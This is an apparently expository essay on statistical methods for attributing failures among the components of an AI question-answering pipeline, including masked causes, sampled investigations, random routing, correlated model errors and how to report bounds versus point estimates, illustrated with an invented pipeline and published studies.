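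Masking also differed between components. About 10 of the retriever's 24 failures (42%) were classified as "retriever or language model", compared with 4 of the language model's 28 (14%). Under symmetry, these percentages would be equal. At stage 1, reviewers had identified only 25% of the retriever's failures, but 43% of the language model's and 50% of the tool caller's. This pattern would arise if the logging software often failed to save documents when a search timed out.

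With so few investigations, the pattern could still be due to chance. Craiu and Duchesne's test of symmetry, applied to the invented data, gives a statistic of 6.4 on four degrees of freedom (p = 0.17). This result doesn't justify going back to the symmetric estimate, because the test can easily miss a large asymmetry in a small sample. The test detected asymmetry every time it was present in Craiu and Duchesne's simulations, but each simulation had 1,000 failures, with 30% of masked cases sent to stage 2.

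The analyst should keep each incident's original candidate set after an investigation, because the weights depend on it. Rodrigues and colleagues list the known causes of the hard-drive failures as 35 electronic, 19 head-flight and 52 magnetic, apparently merging the findings of both stages. If the analyst of the invented pipeline merged the findings this way and then assumed symmetry, the retriever's estimate would be 20.5 instead of 24. The loop would assign the retriever 39% of the seven uninvestigated incidents it shares with the model, although investigators traced 71% of the comparable incidents to the retriever.

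### How many incidents to investigate, and which

Craiu and Duchesne wrote in 2004 that the best way to choose cases for stage 2 had received little attention. Standard formulas from survey sampling cover the simpler cases. For a group of N masked incidents, of which n will be investigated, the expected contribution to the squared standard error is

N²/(N − 1) × p(1 − p) × (N − n)/n.

The share p is unknown in advance, but p = 0.5 gives the largest standard error and is therefore a safe choice. The retriever is a suspect in 30 masked incidents of the invented pipeline. If investigators divide their effort between its two groups roughly in proportion to size, the formula gives these results:

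| Investigated, out of 30 | Standard error of the retriever's count |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 27 | 1.0 |

The operator can choose the number based on the decision the estimate will inform. Suppose a new search engine is worth buying if the retriever caused at least 20 of the 60 incidents, and the team expects the answer to be around 24. That estimate would be one standard error above the threshold if the standard error were 4, and two if it were 2.

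In a large backlog, the precision of an estimate depends much more on the number of incidents investigated than on the fraction investigated. To estimate the retriever's share of a group of 1,400 incidents to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an operator would need to investigate about 90 of them. For a group of only 14, the operator would need to investigate 13, and so might as well investigate them all.

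Craiu and Duchesne (2004) warn in *Using EM and Data Augmentation for the Competing Risks Model* that their method can give wrong estimates when stage-2 data are sparse or a large share of cases is masked. They report that the fitting loop converged within 10 to 20 rounds when 30% to 50% of masked cases went to stage 2 and the data set was fairly large. This result concerns the speed of the computation, so it doesn't establish what share of cases must go to stage 2 for a precise estimate.

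Which groups to sample most depends on what the operator wants to know:

- To estimate one component's rate, the operator can skip every group that excludes it. Investigating "language model or tool caller" incidents tells us nothing about the retriever's count.
- To narrow the bounds, incidents with more suspects are better value. Each resolved incident reduces the width of every suspect's range by one, so resolving an incident with three suspects narrows three ranges.
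- To get the smallest standard error for one component, the operator should make the number of investigations in each group proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), divided by the square root of the cost per investigation.

The standard deviation within a group, √(p(1 − p)), is between 0.4 and 0.5 for any share p from 20% to 80%, so sampling in proportion to group size is close to the best plan when investigations cost about the same. A group needs fewer investigations if the same component is nearly always responsible, but the operator needs a few to discover that. Every group needs at least two, because the operator can't tell from one result how much the cases vary.

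### Easy cases and severe cases

Investigators who choose their own cases will probably choose the easy ones. Suppose 14 incidents could have been caused by either the retriever or the model, and the retriever actually caused 10 of them and the model 4. Seven are easy to investigate because a cache still holds the missing documents, but the cache rarely saved anything when a search timed out. As a result, those seven include all four of the model's failures and only three of the retriever's. Doubling the counts to cover all 14 incidents gives the retriever 6 instead of 10.

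The bounds remain correct even with this biased selection, because each investigation identifies a responsible component and the bounds don't depend on any assumption about the uninvestigated incidents. An operator can therefore use investigations that weren't chosen at random to narrow the bounds, but should not extrapolate from them to the other incidents.

Investigating only the most severe incidents causes a similar problem. A bad index rebuild can spoil hundreds of answers, so the team will overestimate the share of incidents caused by the retriever. The team can avoid this by investigating all severe incidents, taking a random sample of the others, and weighting the two groups separately.

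Suppose four of the 16 incidents with three suspects are severe. Investigators examine all four and trace three to the retriever and one to the model. They then examine a random four of the other 12 and trace one to the retriever, two to the model and one to the tool caller. Each severe case counts once, and each sampled case counts three times because it represents three of the 12, so the retriever's estimate is 3 + (3 × 1) = 6. In total, investigators traced four cases to the retriever, three to the model and one to the tool caller. These totals are the same as in the original example, where the retriever's estimate for this group was 8. An analyst therefore needs to know how the team selected the cases to tell which estimate is right.

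*Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data* (Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos, 2020) addresses this problem for HIV patients who stop attending a clinic. The problem arises because programmes can afford to trace only a few of them. The analysis assumes that tracing is unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same recorded characteristics. Recording more characteristics that might affect tracing makes this assumption more plausible. For a pipeline, useful characteristics include the date, the type of request and the number of answers spoiled.

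Selecting incidents at random is safer than adjusting for a biased choice afterwards, because the reasons for the choice may not be in the record. The operator can select incidents with a random-number generator as soon as reviewers have assigned their candidate sets. Selecting them weekly lets investigators start before the system deletes the logs. The weighted estimate depends on the stage-1 diagnoses being right, and adding a few identified incidents to the sample would test this.

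### Investigations that end without an answer

Some investigations will fail because the evidence no longer exists. These unresolved incidents should stay in the sample, because replacing them with others brings back the bias towards easy cases.

Suppose investigators trace four of the seven sampled "retriever or language model" incidents to the retriever and one to the model, but cannot resolve the other two. Dropping those two would give the retriever four-fifths of the group, or 11.2 of the 14 incidents, which is right only if the unresolved cases divide the same way as the resolved ones. Without that assumption, the retriever's share of the sample is between 4/7 and 6/7, which gives it 8 to 12 incidents in the group. If the other groups' results are unchanged, its total estimate is 22 to 26. This range reflects only the uncertainty from the unresolved cases, so the analyst must still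 allow for sampling error.

An investigation can also rule out some suspects without identifying the component that failed. If investigators rule out the tool caller in an incident with three suspects, the retriever and the model remain. The analyst should record this smaller set as the result but keep the incident in its original group for weighting. If many cases remain unresolved, investigators can choose a few at random for a more demanding examination, such as restoring an old version of the whole system.

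### Comparing requests that take different routes

Comparing requests that use different components also provides evidence, without investigating individual incidents. A second invented pipeline calls its tool on half of its requests. It has 90 incidents in 300,000 requests without the tool and 132 in 300,000 with it. The rates are 30 and 44 per 100,000, a difference of 14. If incidents occur independently, the standard error of the difference is √(90 + 132)/3, or about 5, and the 95% interval is about 4 to 24.

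If the retriever and the model each fail at the same rate on both routes, the tool caller causes about 14 incidents per 100,000 requests that use it. This estimate does not require any of the 222 reports to name a component. The comparison also reflects how the tool caller performs in the live system, which a laboratory test of the tool caller alone would not.

With enough routes, an operator could estimate every component's rate by subtraction. Suppose requests that use only the model have 18 incidents per 100,000, those that also use the retriever have 30, and those that use the model, retriever and tool caller have 44. The rates would then be 18 for the model, 12 for the retriever and 14 for the tool caller. This would work even if the retriever and the model always appeared together in candidate sets.

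The difference between routes measures the total effect of using the tool, which may not equal the number of incidents attributed to the tool caller. A calculator might cause 19 incidents per 100,000 requests but prevent 5 that the model's arithmetic mistakes would have caused, which also gives a difference of 14. A long tool result might also cause the model to miss an important sentence in the documents. The decisive-error rule could attribute that failure to the model, although it would not have happened without the tool.

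### When harder requests use the tool

The comparison assumes that requests on the two routes are otherwise alike. They often aren't, because the model tends to call a tool when a question is difficult. For example, easy requests might have 20 incidents per 100,000 and hard ones 60, whether or not they use the tool.

| Route | Easy requests | Hard requests | Incidents from easy requests | Incidents from hard requests | Total |
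|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 225,000 | 75,000 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| With the tool | 120,000 | 180,000 | 24 | 108 | 132 |

These totals are the same as before, but here the tool has no effect. The whole difference arises because 60% of the requests that use the tool are hard, compared with 25% of the others. More traffic would reduce the random error in the estimate of 14, but not its bias.

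If the logs record difficulty, the analyst can compare requests of similar difficulty, and in this example the difference would disappear. But labels such as a question's topic or length capture difficulty only roughly, and the model may call the tool for reasons that the logs don't record.

The operator can solve this problem by randomly assigning the route for requests that either route could handle. The two groups of requests then have the same mix of difficulty on average, including any aspects that nobody measured. Running both routes at the same time also prevents a bad week or a model update from affecting only one of them.

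The analyst should compare requests by their assigned route, even if some do not follow it. Suppose the model calls the tool on only 80% of the requests assigned to use it, and on none of those assigned not to. If the two groups differ by 11.2 incidents per 100,000 requests, the effect is 11.2/0.8 = 14 incidents per 100,000 requests that used the tool. This assumes that the assignment affects a request only if the model calls the tool. Comparing only the requests that followed their assignment would bring back the original bias, because the model might skip the tool on the easiest requests.

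Random routing needs a lot of traffic because incidents are rare. With 300,000 requests on each route, the operator has about an 80% chance of detecting a true increase from 30 to 44 incidents per 100,000 requests. Detecting an increase from 30 to 37 with the same probability would take about 1.1 million requests on each route. The results apply only to the kinds of requests the operator randomised. The experiment would have to exclude requests that the system cannot answer without a tool, such as a request for a customer's current account balance, and the tool caller's incident rate on those requests could be quite different.

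An operator can use sampled investigations to interpret the routing result. Suppose random routing shows that the tool adds 14 incidents per 100,000 requests, but investigators attribute only 9 per 100,000 to the tool caller. If the gap of 5 is too large to be due to chance, using the tool probably makes the retriever or the model fail more often. The operator should then examine both the tool caller and how the tool's results reach the model.

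## Predicting what happens when a component is repaired or replaced

The sampled investigations attributed about 8 of the invented pipeline's 60 incidents to the tool caller. A perfect repair of the tool caller would have left about 52 incidents only if the retriever and the language model had then handled those eight requests correctly, and the count of 8 is not evidence that they would have.

Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, and the tool caller looks up the wrong order. Given the right order, the model might have answered correctly, or it might have mistaken the dispatch date for the delivery date. In the second case, repairing the tool caller would not prevent the incident, because the customer would still get a wrong answer. The effect of the repair therefore depends on how often another component would also have failed on the requests where the tool caller failed.

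If the tool caller caused eight of the 60 incidents in 200,000 requests, repairing it would leave 52 incidents if the repair prevented all eight, and 60 if it prevented none. An analyst who knows only that the tool caller caused between 4 and 28 incidents can predict only that 32 to 60 would remain. Evidence that it caused exactly eight raises the lower figure to 52 but leaves the upper figure at 60. Both ranges assume that the repair does no harm where the tool caller already worked.

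### Why complete records are not enough

Suppose the tool caller in one version of the pipeline fails because of network faults that affect requests at random, while in a second version it fails only on questions so convoluted that the model would have misread them anyway. In both versions, reviewers who look for the component with the faulty output attribute 8 incidents to the tool caller and 52 to the other components. Repairing the tool caller would leave 52 incidents in the first version and 60 in the second.

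Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved a general result of this kind for causes of death. In the standard theory, each person has a potential survival time for every cause, which is the age at which that cause would kill them if it were the only risk. The records contain only the shortest of these times and its cause. Tsiatis showed that some model with independent causes always fits such records perfectly, even if the true causes are dependent, so a good fit is not evidence of independence.

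The resulting error can be large. In Tsiatis's numerical example, 61% of individuals would survive to age 5 (in arbitrary units) if only one of two dependent causes existed. An analyst with perfect records who assumed independence would calculate 47% or 17%, depending on the strength of the dependence.

Peterson published bounds in 1976 that require no assumption about dependence between risks. *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* (Honoré and Lleras-Muney, 2004) explains them with an example. Suppose that by age 60, 15% of people have died of cardiovascular disease and 10% of cancer. If cancer were the only risk, between 75% and 90% would survive to 60. The figure is 90% if none of those who died of cardiovascular disease would have died of cancer by then, and 75% if all of them would have. The pipeline's range of 52 to 60 comes from the same argument, with the tool caller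 in place of cardiovascular disease.

When incidents are rare, assuming that components fail independently gives practically the most optimistic prediction. Under that assumption, the expected number of the tool caller's eight requests on which another component also failed is about 8 × 52/200,000 = 0.002, so the predicted number of remaining incidents is 52.002.

*The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1995) contains a similar warning about a machine with two failure modes and a constant failure rate. If one mode, acting alone, would also have a constant rate, that rate could be anything from the mode's observed rate up to nearly the machine's whole rate. Assuming that the modes are independent gives the lowest value.

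This matters to a safety reviewer who wants to use the tool caller in a second product. The tool caller is responsible for about 4 of the pipeline's 30 incidents per 100,000 requests, so the same reasoning would put its own rate between 4 and 30. Reviewers found correct tool results in the logs for 32 of the 60 incidents, so the tool caller failed in at most 28, which lowers the upper limit to 14 per 100,000 requests. A product with a weaker model could also have incidents caused by tool errors that the present model corrects.

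### Cancer and heart disease

The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s, while the rate from cardiovascular disease had fallen sharply. Progress against cancer could have gone unnoticed, because some of the people saved from heart disease may have been unusually likely to develop cancer. Smoking and obesity contribute to both diseases. Many people concluded instead that cancer research had failed.

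Honoré and Lleras-Muney examined deaths after age 45 from 1970 to 2000. Peterson's bounds were too wide to show whether cancer survival had improved or worsened. They therefore assumed that, within each demographic group, everyone's potential survival time for a given cause had changed by the same factor over time. They made no assumption about how cancer and cardiovascular disease depended on each other.

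Assuming independence, the estimated time until death from cancer rose by about 6% for white men and 9% for white women. Without that assumption, it rose by about 10% and 20%. The version published in *Econometrica*, Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006), also reports fairly tight bounds and much larger improvements than earlier estimates.

The bounds were tight mainly because of the assumption about multiplication. When the 2004 version dropped this assumption for cardiovascular disease, the factor for cancer typically ranged from about 0.5 to 2.3, and 11 of the 12 ranges included no change.

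The 2004 version also estimated how survival would have changed with progress against only one disease. An operator needs the same kind of estimate before choosing a repair. For white men, the chance of surviving past 75 rose from 40.8% in 1970 to 64.6% in 2000. It would have reached 62.3% with progress only against cardiovascular disease, and 43.1% with progress only against cancer.

In this case, the two separate gains add up to the total gain. In a pipeline they may not, because when either of two errors is enough to make an answer wrong, the answer is corrected only if both components are repaired.

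### Rerunning the failed requests

An operator can rerun a failed request with the correct tool result and see whether the rest of the pipeline succeeds. Medical researchers have no equivalent test to show whether a patient who died of heart disease would otherwise have died of cancer.

Investigators have already done part of this work for the invented pipeline. The estimate of 8 consists of four incidents that reviewers traced from the logs and two that investigators traced by rerunning requests. Each of those two represents two incidents. The reruns succeeded with correct tool results, so a repair would have prevented an estimated four incidents. For the other four, reviewers know that the documents were correct and that the answer followed from a wrong tool result, but they don't know what the model would have done with the right one. A repair would therefore leave an estimated 52 to 56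 incidents, before allowing for sampling error. Rerunning those four requests would narrow the range.

The pipeline's decisive-error rule, if applied strictly, requires these reruns, so a reviewer who relies only on the log is assuming how they would turn out. If a rerun still fails, the incident has a joint cause.

Some failed requests will succeed on a second attempt even if nobody repairs anything, so the operator should rerun each request several times with the old tool result and several times with the corrected one, then compare the success rates. Inserting a correct result by hand also simulates a perfect repair, whereas a replacement tool caller will make errors of its own and may return results in a format that the model handles badly.

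Rerunning old incidents cannot show whether a replacement breaks requests that used to succeed, because the requests in those incidents had already failed. The operator also has to rerun requests that succeeded. If the replacement breaks 4 of every 100,000 such requests, the operator would need to rerun about 75,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that breaks.

Randomly routing requests between the old and new tool callers measures the benefits and the damage together, but needs even more traffic. The operator would need about 2.7 million requests on each route to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30 to 26 incidents per 100,000 requests.

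### Causes that components share

Shared causes make it more likely that another component would have failed anyway. *Competing Risks* (Lindqvist, 2006) lists the working environment, manufacture and maintenance among the shared causes in hardware. In an AI pipeline, two components may run on the same base model, use the same prompt or handle the same difficult request.

When errors in a series system overlap on the same requests, there are fewer incidents, but repairing a single component prevents fewer of them. Suppose the retriever and the model each make an error on 30 of every 100,000 requests, and either error spoils the answer. If the errors fall on different requests, there are 60 incidents, and repairing one component leaves 30. If they fall on the same requests, there are 30 incidents, and repairing one component prevents none of them.

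Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the effect of using one base model in two roles, in 18,000 runs where one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the runs in which at least one failed. If the two agents failed equally often, each failed in about 95% of the runs in which the other did. Using a different model for one agent significantly weakened the association between their failures. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

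A shared prompt can link failures on unrelated requests. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that one model tended to get right or wrong together. Ali detected none when the model's answers were drawn independently, but groups appeared when all the questions in a test run shared a random seed or a prompt with worked examples. One bad example in a pipeline's prompt could therefore cause a cluster of incidents. Editing the prompt would change every component that uses it, so the operator should predict the effect on those components together.

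Models that have little else in common can fail on the same difficult requests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared the errors 15 models made when estimating unfamiliar quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.827, or 0.64 to 0.67 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Errors from models in the same family were not distinguishably more alike than errors from other models. Removing questions with suspected answer-key mistakes changed the results little.

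Using better models may not stop components from failing on the same requests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The 60% figure measures how similar the errors are, but to predict the effect of a repair, we need to know how often both components fail on the same request.

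*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures the overlap between two models' errors as the share of cases where both give the same wrong answer, out of those where at least one is wrong. Across four pairs of models, this share ranged from 0.021 to 0.465, so an operator should measure the overlap for the models actually in use.

### What redundancy adds

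Shared causes are most damaging when a component is meant to cover for another's failures. Reliability engineers often describe them with the *common-cause fraction*, or beta factor, which is the share of a component's failure rate that comes from events that disable the whole redundant group at once. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) traces the beta factor to Fleming and notes that it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems.

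If two redundant models each fail on 1% of requests and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of requests. Suppose instead that the common-cause fraction is 10%, meaning that 10% of each model's failures come from events that disable both. Those events then disable both models on 0.1% of requests, and separate failures coincide on another 0.008%. The pair fails about 11 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

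For larger groups, the common-cause fraction for each pair does not determine how many components fail together. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several models of a 30-component system that all have the same fraction for each pair. In the most severe scenario, the average number of components lost in the first failure ranges from about 2 to 15 across the models.

Joint failures are also hard to estimate because they are rare. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) gives an example with four redundant components and 36 failure events. One component failed in 35 of the events, and two failed in the other. An analyst who initially expects 0.5% of events to disable all four components has to decide how much weight to give that expectation. If it counts as much as ten observations,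 the updated estimate is 0.11%, but if it counts as much as one, the estimate is 0.014%. Troffaes and colleagues consider any weight from one to ten reasonable and recommend reporting a range of results.

Voting among models can also fail when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

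### Building a prediction from component tests

The predictions so far use incidents from the whole pipeline. An operator can also test each component separately and combine the results, which is the only option for a replacement that has never been in service.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called HIP-LLM for the testing step. It divides requests into types, estimates the model's failure probability for each, and weights the results by the *operational profile*, the mix of requests the system receives in use. It repeats the calculation with many priors and reports the range of results. The method assumes the model handles each task in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues state that agentic workflows, in which earlier results affect later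 tasks, violate this assumption.

To calculate a system's failure rate from its components' rates, an analyst also needs to know how failures overlap. Otherwise, the analyst can only place the failure rate of a series system between the largest component rate and the sum of all the component rates. This range is a useful 14 to 30 per 100,000 requests when components fail on 12, 14 and 4 of every 100,000, but it is 25% to 100% when four components each fail 25% of the time.

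Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow such ranges by running the components together and measuring how often particular combinations succeed. In one four-stage system, adding four such measurements to the original ten raised the guaranteed success rate from 25% to 41%. They also prove that fitting a standard model of dependence can be worse than leaving the range wide, because if the model is wrong, more data narrows the interval around the wrong value.

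In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) extended HIP-LLM to a system that combines several models. Their pipeline reads a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and lists the chemical's official hazard statements. They ran each of three models ten times on each of nine substances, and 267 of the 270 calls were valid. GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed 7 times and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed 30 times.

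They then predicted how a majority vote would perform. If v is the chance that the voting software itself fails, and Φ is the chance that at least two models fail, the system's failure probability is

v + (1 − v) × Φ.

They calculated this separately for substances with one hazard statement and substances with several, using v = 0.001 and assuming the models failed independently. They weighted the results 20% to 80%, a mix they chose for illustration. As a check, they applied the method to the actual votes.

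| System | Failure probability, counting calls | Failure probability, counting substances |
|---|---|---|
| Best model alone | 0.0005 to 0.036 | 0.004 to 0.335 |
| Majority vote, predicted | 0.036 to 0.062 | 0.048 to 0.407 |
| Majority vote, measured | 0.012 to 0.050 | 0.004 to 0.322, or 0.116 to 0.401 |

Counting calls makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. A model that failed on any run of a substance failed on most runs of that substance, so ten runs provided little more information than one. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead, the ranges widened so much that the data could not distinguish the vote from the best model. The measured vote has two ranges because it failed on acetone in only one of ten runs, and only the higher range counts that as a failure. Even these ranges reflect only the choice of prior and leave out sampling error.

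The predicted and measured ranges overlap, but this is weak support for the method because both came from the same runs. Tunctürk and colleagues call it a consistency check. It is also little evidence about whether the two models' failures are independent. Gemini's failures all came from one substance and Qwen's from three others. If one substance for Gemini and three for Qwen were chosen at random from the seven with several hazard statements, there would be a four in seven chance that the models had no failing substance in common.

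Tunctürk and colleagues tested the effect of shared causes of failure, but only those that make all three models fail. Such causes cannot produce more failures than the best model has, so including them raised the top of the predicted range only from 0.062 to 0.072. A cause shared by the two weaker models could have a larger effect. On substances with several hazard statements, Gemini failed in 10% of calls and Qwen in 43%. Both could fail together in 0% to 10% of cases, depending on how much their failures overlap. If their failures were independent, the figure would be about 4%.

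If the voting software itself failed on 5% of requests, the predicted range would be 0.083 to 0.108, hardly better than the 0.082 to 0.126 for Gemini alone. Only one vote actually failed. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree, and Qwen had left out a hazard statement. The calculation did not include this two-model fallback.

### When tests and field reports disagree

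Before comparing a test result with bounds from incident reports, the operator should make sure that both use the same definition of failure, mix of requests and denominator. Both ranges should also allow for chance variation, which makes the field range for the invented tool caller 0.5 to 20.2 incidents per 100,000 requests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 14 per 100,000, the operator would need about 21,400 independent tests without a failure.

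Suppose the operator tests the tool caller on 80,000 requests sampled from live traffic and finds 32 errors. The rate is 40 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 27 to 57, which lies entirely above the field range. At that rate, the tool caller would have made about 80 errors in the original 200,000 requests, more than the 60 incidents reported for the whole pipeline. There are several possible explanations:

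- The language model corrects many of the tool caller's errors, so they never become incidents.
- Users fail to report many of the resulting wrong answers.
- Reviewers wrongly removed the tool caller from some candidate sets.

The operator can start by running the 32 failed requests through the whole pipeline. If most of the final answers are right, the model is correcting the errors, so the field range is still a sound guide to incidents in this pipeline, but the test result is the better guide for a product whose model might not correct them. If most of the answers are wrong, the operator should look for unreported incidents and recheck the candidate sets.

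A test range entirely below the field range suggests faults that arise only in the assembled system, such as timeouts under heavy traffic. It could also mean that the test requests were too easy or that reviewers blamed the tool caller for other components' failures. Replaying the requests from the tool caller's identified incidents through that component alone would help distinguish these explanations.

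If the test and field ranges estimate the same rate and overlap, the operator can combine them by keeping only the overlap. For example, a test range of 8 to 25 and a field range of 0.5 to 20.2 would give 8 to 20.2. But wide ranges overlap easily, so the overlap is little evidence that either range is right.

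## Choosing between a bound and a point estimate, and reporting it

In the invented pipeline, the first round of reports gives a range of 3 to 18 retriever incidents per 100,000 requests, symmetric masking gives 6.4, and the sampled investigations give 12. An analyst's choice of which of these to show a manager or a customer depends partly on which assumptions the analyst can defend and partly on how people read ranges.

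### The case for bounds

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers should start with what they can conclude from the data under assumptions that are easy to believe. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. The bounds of 3 and 18 require no assumption about how masking arises. The estimate of 6.4 depends on masking being symmetric, and it was about half of what the investigations suggested.

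People who disagree about the causes of masked incidents can also still agree on a bound. A retriever's supplier and its customer may disagree about what caused the 30 masked incidents in which the retriever is a suspect, but both can accept that the retriever caused between 6 and 36 of the 60 incidents.

A point estimate can leave out much of the uncertainty caused by missing information, even when it is reported with a confidence interval. In *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012*, Ruhm (2016) found that about a quarter of death certificates for drug poisoning named no specific drug. In 2012, 38.6% of the certificates mentioned opioid painkillers. Ruhm estimated that the share would have been 54.3% (95% confidence interval 53.6% to 55.0%) if every certificate had named at least one drug. Without a model of the missing information, the share could be anywhere from 38.6%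 to about 63%, a range of about 24 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the confidence interval. The upper bound would be higher still if some certificates named one drug but left out others.

Whether a bound is too wide to be useful depends on the decision. A range of 3 to 18 incidents per 100,000 requests over the period does not help in choosing which component to repair, but it rules out a rate of 25. The usual objection to bounds is that they are too wide to help anyone. Manski recounts that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed in 1954 that survey analysts allow for the worst errors that missing answers could cause. Cochran later judged the resulting values too large to be useful.

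### The case for point estimates

Managers have to act, and a range of incident rates may not make clear what they should do. As Manski argues, they can choose sensibly without settling on one value, by using a decision rule that takes the whole range into account. But different rules can lead to different actions, so managers still have to judge which rule to use.

A better argument against reporting only the bounds is that engineers often know something about masking. If they know that the logging software loses documents at random, the bounds alone ignore that knowledge, though it may not be enough to justify a single value. The engineers who could put a limit on the share of retriever failures caused by timeouts had grounds for a narrower range, but not for a point estimate.

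Refusing to estimate can also mislead. The 38.6% in the drug statistics is the lowest value the certificates allow for the share of deaths that involved opioid painkillers. Slavova, Delcher and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose*, call the assumptions behind Ruhm's adjustment and a similar one reasonable but difficult to verify. An adjusted figure with a stated assumption is still a better guide than an unadjusted one that readers mistake for the true rate.

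### How people read ranges

People who see only a range tend to make their own assumptions about which values in it are most likely, and *At Home on the Range* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that these assumptions vary substantially. Some people treat every value as equally likely, others favour the middle, and a few favour the ends. In an experiment on cancer risk described in the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, about half of the respondents took the highest number to be the correct one, even though the text gave a much lower figure as the most likely.

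*Seeing what you want to see* reports that people's motivations and worldviews affect how they interpret an ambiguous range, though less so when someone makes the correct interpretation clear. A supplier might read "3 to 18" as a rate near 3, while an unhappy customer might read it as near 18.

Some readers will make their own point estimate if a report leaves it out. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) showed people charts of a fantasy sports team's predicted scores with and without a new player, and asked whether the player was worth buying. Of the 67 people who first saw charts with the averages marked and relied on those marks, 44 tried to estimate the averages by eye once the marks were gone. Only about 10% of those who saw intervals mentioned comparing the gap between the two ranges with the ranges' width.

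In that experiment, the middle of each interval was the average, but with masking bounds the midpoint is no better supported than any other value in the interval. The midpoints for the invented pipeline are 21 incidents for the retriever, 31 for the model and 16 for the tool caller, which add up to 68 even though there were only 60 incidents.

Adding a best estimate helps, but it can create a different misunderstanding. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that fewer people think all values in a range are equally likely when the range comes with a best estimate and a confidence level. This helps with ordinary sampling error, where values near the estimate usually are more likely, but with masked incidents it helps only if the assumption behind the estimate is right. An analyst who prints "6.4 (3 to 18)" without saying that the estimate assumes symmetric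 masking may lead readers to believe that 18 is very unlikely, which the incident reports do not show.

Some evidence suggests that giving a range does not make analysts look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. Saying only that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust more, by 0.26 points for the number and 0.12 for the source.

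Much wider ranges might have a different effect on trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* varied the width of a range around an unemployment figure, and this made no difference to trust. But even the widest range extended only about 10% above and below the estimate, whereas the retriever's upper bound is six times its lower bound.

The evidence favours reporting both the bound and the point estimate, with the estimate's assumption beside it and a sentence explaining what the range covers. Most of these experiments tested members of the public, so the results may not apply to engineers reading an incident report.

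### Three decisions

**Does the retriever meet a limit of 20?** Suppose a supplier promises that its retriever will cause no more than 20 incidents per 100,000 requests. If the promise covers the 200,000 requests the pipeline has already handled, the upper bound is enough to show that the retriever met the limit. It caused at most 36 incidents, or 18 per 100,000 requests, and the limit allows 40.

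If the promise is about the underlying rate, the analyst must also allow for chance, which raises the upper limit to about 25. The retriever might therefore break the promise in the long run. The lower limit is about 1, so the customer cannot show a breach either. The result depends on whether the contract requires the supplier to prove compliance or the customer to prove a breach. The two should agree on this before anyone counts incidents.

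The retriever would pass easily under the symmetric estimate, which puts its rate at 6.4 with an upper confidence limit of 13.5. It also passes under the estimate from the sampled investigations, but only narrowly, with a rate of 12 and an upper limit of 19. The second estimate is more trustworthy because it does not depend on masking being symmetric.

The bounds from the original reports don't show which component the team should repair first, because the model may have caused up to 44 more incidents than the retriever or up to 24 fewer. The symmetric estimate attributes 40.1 incidents to the model and 12.8 to the retriever. The investigated sample gives estimates of 28 and 24, but the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 incidents, so the retriever may well have caused more.

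The model is the better component to repair under both estimates, but the expected benefit differs. A team that trusted the symmetric estimate would expect a perfect repair of the model to prevent two-thirds of the incidents. The sample suggests that it would prevent fewer than half, even if no other component would have failed on the same requests. If repairing the model costs twice as much as repairing the retriever, the model is still the better choice under the symmetric estimate, but the sample suggests that repairing the retriever would prevent more incidents for the money.

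Better logging can raise a component's rate of identified incidents even when the component causes no more incidents than before. Suppose the team improves its logs, and the next 200,000 requests also bring 60 incidents. The retriever causes 24 of them, as it did in the previous period, but reviewers now trace 14 to it instead of 6. A chart of identified incidents would show the retriever's rate rising from 3 to 7 per 100,000 requests.

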